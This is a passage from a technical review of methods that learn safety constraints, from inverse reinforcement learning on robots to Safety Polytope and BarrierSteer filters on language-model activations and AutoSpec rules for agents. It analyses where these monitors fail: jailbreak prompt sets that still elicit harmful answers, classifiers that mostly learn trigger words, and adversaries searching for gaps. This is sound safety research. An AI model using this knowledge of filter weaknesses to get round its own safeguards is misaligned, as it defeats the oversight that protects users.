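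*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested four methods on contaminated data: the penalty method, the binary classifier, the method of Anwar and colleagues, and VICRL. For all five simulated robots, the researchers inserted random actions while generating the expert data, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs contained at least one violation.

As the share of violating runs grew, the trained policies broke the true rule significantly more often and earned less reward before their first violation. The penalty method and the binary classifier were affected most. The method of Anwar and colleagues was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply when 80% of the runs contained violations. The researchers concluded that designing an algorithm robust to such violations is still an open problem.

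The ranking needs some care, because on HalfCheetah with clean data, the method of Anwar and colleagues already broke the rule in 40% of runs, while the penalty method broke it in none. The method of Anwar and colleagues therefore had less room to get worse, which partly explains its robustness.

The design also differs from the speeding example in that a speeder breaks the rule to gain something, whereas a random action breaks it by accident and usually makes the run less efficient as well. The experiment therefore mixes violation with inefficiency. The share of forbidden steps may also have been far below 80%, since one is enough to mark a run as violating.

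Inefficiency alone can also distort a best guess. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that its method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would learn some other constraint under which they look optimal. (Methods that use cheaper paths can allow for inefficiency with a cost threshold.)

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes unsafe examples as common in human demonstrations and its trees as naturally robust to a limited number of them. This tolerance is useful, but it becomes a guarantee only if the number of unsafe examples is known.

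### Demonstrators who obey different rules

A demonstrator can appear to break a rule because they are following a different one. If a dataset combines driving recordings from Britain and France, both sides of the road look permitted, even though every driver obeyed the law. Trimming would not help, because neither group is a small minority.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, address this case. Their method receives unlabelled runs from several types of agent and learns a separate constraint for each type. As Liu and colleagues explain, it alternates between three tasks:

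1. For each type, a neural network estimates how probable each combination of state and action is. The method assigns every run to the type under which it is most probable.
2. For each type, the method learns a constraint from the runs assigned to it, using the likelihood approach described earlier.
3. It trains a policy for each type, with a bonus for behaviour that is recognisable as that type's.

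The bonus keeps the policies from drifting together, which would make the types impossible to tell apart.

Separating demonstrators by type works best when the types behave differently throughout a run. British and French drivers always keep to different sides of the road, but a lorry and a car with different speed limits look the same in a traffic jam. If the method files a fast car's run under "lorry", that run has the same effect on the inferred lorry limit as a speeding lorry's run. A cautious learner would therefore still have to trim within each group, and m would have to cover misfiled runs as well as real violations.

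### Demonstrators who want different things

People may also share a rule and differ only in their aims. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents a method for this case, called MOCI, and tests it on small grids with grass, rock and water. Some agents like walking on grass and others on rock, but none may enter the water. The learner receives 20 unlabelled runs, ten from each group, and knows only that there are two groups. It repeats these steps:

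1. Estimate the probability that each run came from each group, given the current estimates of preferences and constraints.
2. Adjust each group's preferences to make its runs more probable.
3. Among the cells that no run has visited, add prohibitions one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry do, until the improvement in fit is no larger than a threshold.

On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. If each cell is classified as either forbidden or permitted, an error of 0.027 means that fewer than one of the 25 cells was wrong on average.

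An experiment in an appendix suggests that separating the two groups does not explain this result. The researchers ran MOCI on 50 mixed datasets, once with two groups and once with a single group.

| | One group assumed | Two groups assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Forbidden cells found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Inferred prohibitions that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |

These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets. Even with one group, MOCI's error was about a tenth of that of the other two methods. The advantage probably comes mostly from learning the preferences at all, since the other methods start from a fixed reward.

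### How a preference passes for a prohibition

The threshold in step 3 determines when avoidance counts as evidence of a rule. If the model predicts that a share q of runs will enter a cell and none does, forbidding the cell improves the average log-likelihood by −log(1 − q). With the threshold of 0.05 that the researchers used in the appendix, MOCI forbids any unvisited cell whose predicted share is above about 5%.

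At this setting, MOCI can forbid a permitted cell by chance alone. If 10% of runs would enter the cell, there is a 12% probability that none of 20 runs does, and MOCI would then forbid it. In a published example, the method correctly identified the water as forbidden but also forbade several ordinary cells that neither group had visited.

Shared preferences can produce the same error. If everyone dislikes a muddy path but the learner underestimates how much, it predicts more visits than it observes and concludes that the path is forbidden. The researchers warn that a low threshold has this effect. A high threshold misses real constraints. At a threshold of 2, the highest they consider, the model could forbid a cell only if it predicted that more than 86% of runs would enter it.

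A learner can also mistake a rule for a preference. MOCI gave water a negative preference weight for both groups, although the agents avoided it because a rule required it. The more of the avoidance this apparent dislike explains, the weaker the evidence for a rule. If the dislike lowers the expected share of visits to a cell from 10% to 4%, the improvement from forbidding that cell drops from 0.105 to 0.041, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the learner misses the rule.

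Missing a rule is dangerous, because an agent with a stronger reason to cross the water will do so. Inferring a rule that doesn't exist mostly makes the agent less efficient, but if the learner assumes a shape for the forbidden region, this mistake can also lead it to classify a forbidden place as safe.

MOCI doesn't protect against demonstrators who break the rule. It considers only unvisited cells as possible constraints, so a single run through a water cell would permanently rule that cell out. According to the paper, MOCI also can't learn rules that people occasionally break, such as speed limits, and the user must supply the number of groups. Like m, this number comes from outside the data.

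### Comparing runs instead of demonstrating them

People who can't demonstrate a task safely may still be able to judge which of two runs is safer. Their judgements can label a run as unsafe without any assumption about how efficient a demonstrator is. Liu and colleagues describe an early method of this kind by Papadimitriou and Brown, in which groups of demonstrations are ranked and runs from the better group are expected to score better by a margin.

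Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, ask for two kinds of label: which of two runs is safer, and whether each run is safe. Like most work of this type, their method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in cost into a probability of preference:

P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

If the runs have costs of 1 and 3, an annotator prefers the cheaper one with probability 88%.

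Soft constraints are difficult to learn from comparisons because they limit an average, and comparisons mainly reveal an order. Suppose the average cost may be at most 5, and a policy has nine runs that cost 1 and one disastrous run that costs 91. The average is 10, so the policy is unsafe. A model that gives the disastrous run a cost of 21 ranks all ten runs correctly and still classifies that run as unsafe, but its estimate of the average is 3, so the policy passes. Li and colleagues argue that safety costs typically have such heavy tails because one accident tends to lead to others.

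Li and colleagues' remedy is a "dead zone". The learned limit is 0, and ordinary training pushes the cost of an unsafe run above that limit. Their method pushes the cost above a positive number δ, usually 1, which stretches the upper tail of the cost distribution. They prove that this makes the tail heavier than ordinary training does, but not that it matches the true tail. During policy training, the method adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that annotators report.

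The table gives the average true cost of the trained policies in six simulated tasks. RLSF is an earlier method that learns from feedback on segments of runs.

| Task | Cost limit | With dead zone | Standard Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.66 | 5.58 | 3.26 |
| Walker | 5 | 4.62 | 4.91 | 3.66 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 4.85 | 5.89 | 4.05 |
| Reach a goal | 20 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
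| Push a box | 35 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 4.26 |

The dead-zone method met every limit on average, while the standard model exceeded five of the six. RLSF was the safest, but its return on the button task was −2.01, against 8.73 for the dead-zone method. The standard model failed on that task even though it was slightly more accurate than the dead-zone model (82% against 80%), which shows that a constraint can classify runs well and still produce an unsafe policy.

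These are averages over five training runs, and some runs must have exceeded the limit. In box-pushing, for instance, the average cost was only 0.14 below the limit, with a standard deviation of 3.13. When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 in all six tasks, their method slightly exceeded it in two.

The size of the dead zone strongly affects the cost. In the goal task, initial values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 2 led to costs of 28.1, 27.5, 18.5 and 16.5, respectively. The experimenters could see that 1 was a good choice because they knew the true costs. A user with only the labels would have to rely on the automatic adjustment.

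### Errors in human judgement

No people took part in these robot experiments. A program generated the 20,000 labels per task from the true costs, so every label was correct. In the goal task, it labelled a run as safe if its cost was at most 20, where each collision adds 1. To match these labels, a human annotator would have to tell 20 collisions from 21 in a run of 1,000 steps. Most of the runs came from an agent trained on the true costs, and someone who didn't know the constraint could not train such an agent.

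Li and colleagues tested what happens when some preference labels are wrong. They measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions.

| Wrong labels | Goal task, dead zone | Goal task, standard | Driving task, dead zone | Driving task, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

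In the goal task, the dead-zone method's error more than doubled when 10% of the labels were wrong, and its advantage was gone at 30%. Wrong labels had less effect in the driving task, which Li and colleagues attribute to its clearer boundaries, such as lane lines. The test doesn't show how often the resulting policies broke the limit, so the effect on safety is uncertain.

People's mistakes are also unlikely to be purely random. If annotators consistently overlook near misses, for example, extra labels only repeat the error.

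Annotators may also let other aims influence their answers. If an annotator is asked which of two drives is safer but favours the quicker one, a learner that does not correct for this will learn that driving slowly is dangerous. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that existing methods require the task and safety objectives to be separated in advance, for example by collecting a different type of label for each. Its method instead treats people's comparisons as an unknown mixture of several objectives.

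## Safety limits learned inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes its internal state, thousands of numbers that encode the text so far. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces the Safety Polytope, a method for learning a safety limit on these numbers. It borrows the idea of a convex safe set from CoCoRL, which Chen and Krause also helped to develop.

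### Text as a constrained decision process

Chen and colleagues treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The language model is the policy, because it gives each possible token a probability. Each cost measures a kind of harm, such as incitement or the disclosure of private data, and has a limit.

CoCoRL's proof still applies to language models if each demonstrator is a whole policy, such as one model. If two models both keep their average harm per conversation within a limit, so does a system that picks one of them at random before each conversation. To show that policies other than such mixtures are safe, CoCoRL needs features whose weighted sums give the costs. Using one feature per state-action pair won't work because the number of possible texts is unlimited, so someone has to find features that capture harm.

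Chen and colleagues use the model's internal state at an intermediate layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers in two of their models and 1,536 in the third. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which high-level concepts correspond to directions in this space. A limit on one harmful concept is then a linear inequality, φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ, and the states that satisfy all K inequalities form the polytope.

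### From averages to single states

CoCoRL's safe set consists of averages over all the runs of a policy, whereas the Safety Polytope consists of internal states at single moments, so CoCoRL's safety proof doesn't apply to it. The proof relies on the fact that choosing between two safe policies by coin flip produces their average. Choosing between two internal states this way doesn't produce the state halfway between them, which may not correspond to any text.

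Suppose a rule forbids revealing who has which disease. One feature measures how precisely a text identifies a patient, and another measures how precisely it describes a diagnosis. A text at (1, 0) names a person and a text at (0, 1) describes a disease, and both are harmless. A text at (0.5, 0.5) partly identifies the patient and partly describes the diagnosis, which may be enough to reveal who has the disease. If it is, the safe set isn't convex, because a point midway between two safe points is unsafe, even though each concept has its own direction.

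The method also passes the internal state through a "concept encoder", which computes 16,384 weighted sums and replaces the negative ones with zero. The safe region is convex in these features but not necessarily in the original state. For example, an encoder could turn a number x into the two features max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). If their sum must be at least 1, −2 and 2 are safe but their average, 0, is not.

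### A boundary trained on safe and unsafe examples

CoCoRL computes its convex hull with the Quickhull algorithm, whose running time grows roughly as N^(d/2) for N examples in d dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 10⁶¹⁴⁴ steps.

A linear program can check whether a state lies in the hull without computing the hull's faces, but new states would nearly always lie outside it. If the 4,096 numbers in a state were independent, a new state would fall within the range of 999 earlier ones on any single number with probability 99.8%, but on all of them with a probability of only about 1 in 3,600. The hull is smaller than the box these ranges form, so the probability of falling inside it is even lower. The numbers in real internal states are correlated, which raises the probability, but a filter that permitted only the hull would probably still reject almost all text.

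Chen and colleagues train the boundary, a set of inequalities, as a classifier on examples labelled safe or unsafe. A safe example adds a penalty unless it satisfies every inequality by a set margin. An unsafe example adds a penalty unless it violates the one inequality the algorithm assigned to it by the same margin.

Replacing the hull with a classifier removes the one-sided error. Suppose there is one feature, with safe examples at 2 and 4 and an unsafe one at 10. The hull runs from 2 to 4. A classifier that leaves equal margins puts the boundary at 7 and permits 6, although the true limit could be 5. It divides the region between 4 and 10 without evidence about where in that region the limit lies. A classifier may also misclassify its own training examples, whereas a hull always contains the examples it is built from.

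The labels are also rough. In the main experiments, every token gets the label of its whole response, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe.

An appendix gives a bound on the number of examples needed to learn a polytope. The bound grows with the number of inequalities and shrinks as the margin widens, but doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. It assumes that some polytope perfectly separates the safe and unsafe examples, that training finds a solution, and that the encoder is restricted to a certain kind. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify. Even if they hold, the bound limits only the total error, so some permitted states may be unsafe.

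### Moving a state back into the region

Before each token, a program checks the model's internal state and changes it only if it is outside the polytope. In that case, the program looks for the nearest state inside, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes to its numbers. The remaining layers then compute the next token from the new state.

The search is approximate. It takes 100 small steps, trying to minimize the sum of the distance moved and a penalty for violating the inequalities, so it may stop outside the polytope. For one model, Ministral-8B, the penalty had a weight of 0.25, so changing one number by one unit lowers the sum only if it reduces the total violation by more than four units. Even a perfect search could therefore end outside the polytope.

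Moving a state into the polytope doesn't guarantee harmless text either, because the later layers may never have processed such a state. Chen and colleagues report that Ministral-8B often produced incoherent text when its states were corrected in response to adversarial prompts.

### Results on three models

The safety tests used nine sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. General ability is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The plain network has as many parameters as the polytope. Its average rates of harmful answers were calculated for this report from the published results on the nine sets.

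| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, polytope | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Classification accuracy, plain network | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| Harmful answers, no defence | 12.9% | 55.8% | 27.6% |
| Harmful answers, polytope | 0.3% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Harmful answers, plain network | 5.1% | 40.5% | 16.4% |
| General ability, without and with polytope | 45.8%, 45.7% | 63.4%, 63.3% | 52.7%, 52.7% |

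The plain network classified states better but was worse at correcting them. Chen and colleagues attribute the polytope's better corrections to its geometry, but flat boundaries can't be the whole explanation. With the polytope but no concept encoder, Ministral-8B gave harmful answers 51.5% of the time on seven of the nine sets, slightly more than the 47.9% with no defence.

The average for Qwen2-1.5B combines two very different results. For each model, Chen and colleagues reserved one of the nine sets for testing and trained the polytope on the three others that worked best against that model. The reserved set was the same for all the models. On this set, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers every time, with or without the polytope. On the other eight, its rate of harmful answers fell from 18.5% to 0.8%, with a sharp drop even on the five that weren't used in training. The polytope did better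 on the reserved set with the other models, reducing harmful answers from 60% to 2% on Llama2-7B and from 100% to 14% on Ministral-8B.

The polytope also flagged many harmless states. In one comparison, the program wrote "Sorry" after each detected violation instead of correcting the state, and Ministral-8B's exam score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The corrections were evidently mild enough to leave most exam answers intact.

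### The shape of the boundary

In July 2026, Uehara, Imai and colleagues examined how many inequalities are needed and whether the boundary should be flat in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. They replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state with a few active features and can reconstruct the state from them. They then grouped the unsafe states into clusters and started with one inequality per cluster.

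For 12 of 14 kinds of harm, two inequalities were enough for 95% to 99% accuracy on the model Qwen3.5-9B. With random starting directions on a smaller model, the best number had ranged from 5 to 25. The result doesn't show whether one inequality would have been enough, because the score used to choose the number of clusters isn't defined for a single cluster.

Uehara and colleagues also tried enclosing the unsafe states in cones or cylinders. The table shows averages over the 14 kinds of harm for models trained on all 14 together.

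| Boundary | Accuracy | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 93.4% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Cones | 95.3% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Cylinders | 95.0% | 1.9% | 8.1% |

The flat boundary was the least accurate but missed the fewest violations, which matters more than overall accuracy for a safety limit. Some of its extra false alarms may come from how the inequalities were scaled rather than from their shape.

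If the cones are the better description, a convex hull of safe states could include unsafe ones. For example, if an unsafe cone opens upwards from (0, 0) and reaches 45 degrees to each side, the points (−2, 1) and (2, 1) are safely outside it, but their midpoint, (0, 1), is inside. Of the 36 trained cones, 27 were narrower than a half-space.

Despite its high accuracy on familiar data, the polytope added little protection in a separate test of 482 prompts on Qwen2-1.5B. It raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, while the share of helpful prompts allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%.

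*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses curved boundaries and treats them as control barrier functions, which also serve as safety filters for robots. Tran and colleagues prove that, under local assumptions, their correction keeps a state inside the learned region or moves it towards it. The theorem doesn't establish that the region contains only harmless states, and they acknowledge that it doesn't provide strict guarantees for the generated text.

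They also retested the Safety Polytope on harmful requests absent from the training data. With the polytope, 23.9% of Ministral-8B's answers and 5.4% of Qwen2-1.5B's were still harmful, compared with 0.8% and 0.7% with their own method. On Llama2-7B, 6.9% of answers were harmful with the polytope, slightly more than the 6.1% with no defence.

### Readable rules for agents

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses records of the actions language model agents take, when running code or controlling a robot, to improve rules written by experts. Each rule combines yes/no properties of an action, such as whether it deletes files or whether a robot is near a danger zone. People label whole records as safe or unsafe, and the rules flag a record if any action in it matches a rule.

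The tool, AutoSpec, repeats four steps:

1. Find the safe records that the rules flag and the unsafe ones they miss.
2. Use a logic program to find the smallest combination of properties that separates the two groups.
3. Generate changes to the rules, such as a new condition, an exception or an additional rule.
4. Keep the change that most improves the score.

For example, a rule that flags every destructive file operation might gain an exception for temporary files. Another rule could then catch deletions that use a command the first rule did not cover.

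Ma and colleagues collected 191 records of code execution and 100 of simulated household robots. The language-model classifier in the table received ten labelled examples.

| | Code: false alarms | Code: missed violations | Robots: false alarms | Robots: missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Language-model classifier | 0 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

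The paper says these results come from records held back from learning, but the robot counts imply 52 unsafe records, which is every unsafe record in that dataset. A separate test, which used 70% of the records for learning and 30% for testing, is therefore a better guide to performance on new tasks. In that test, AutoSpec missed about one in twelve violations for code and raised no false alarms. For robots, it missed one in nine violations, and one in five of its alarms was false.

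AutoSpec isn't designed to err on the safe side. Its main score, F1, gives missed violations and false alarms equal weight:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The expert rules for code caught 37 of 38 violations and had 31 false alarms, for a score of 0.70. Rules that missed five violations but had no false alarms would score 0.93, so AutoSpec would rank them higher. If two sets of rules tie, it selects the one whose alarms are more often correct.

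The rules are at least easy to check. Ten practitioners rated the rules 4.97 out of 5 for interpretability, compared with 3.45 for the classifier's explanations. A reviewer can see which condition allowed a dangerous action, which is much harder with 16,384 encoded features.

### What a guaranteed limit would need

A guarantee requires features in which the safety rule has a known shape. For example, the set of safe states might be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two safe states is also safe. Researchers could test this in a language model by averaging pairs of safe internal states, letting the model continue from each average, and checking whether the text is harmful. Harmful text would refute convexity, but harmless text wouldn't prove it, because researchers can't test every pair.

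The examples labeled safe must also be safe. Trimming the hull to allow for wrong labels helps little in so many dimensions, because with 4,096 dimensions, one wrong label in 4,097 can leave the trimmed region empty. Human annotators are unlikely to be more accurate than that, and labels copied from a whole response to each of its tokens certainly aren't.

Even with perfect labels, a classifier can fail on requests unlike those it was trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to recognise harmful requests. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on requests from the same datasets, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar sets. They had mostly learned phrasing and trigger words. When the researchers kept the wording but replaced the harmful content, for example by changing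 a request about making a bomb to one about making bread, the classifiers recognised 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless.

The Safety Polytope's failure on the reserved set for Qwen2-1.5B looks similar to what Wang and colleagues found when they tested prompt classifiers. The polytope did well on the five other sets that weren't used in training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026) addresses the same problem of making such classifiers work on the inputs they receive in use. More data from ordinary conversations wouldn't fully solve this problem. Bounds on how often a new case falls outside the examples assume that new cases and examples come from the same source, but someone who wants a harmful answer can search for cases the examples left out.

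Agent records come closer to meeting these conditions. A cautious version of AutoSpec could permit an action only if its exact combination of properties had occurred in a safe record, and refer every other action to a person. With 16 to 24 properties, there are between 65,536 and about 17 million combinations, many of which would probably never occur. This filter would never permit a forbidden action, however unusual the task, as long as the labels were correct and the properties captured everything relevant to safety. The second condition is hard to meet because reading a password and contacting an outside server may each be harmless alone but dangerous in sequence. At least one property would therefore have to record the agent's earlier actions.
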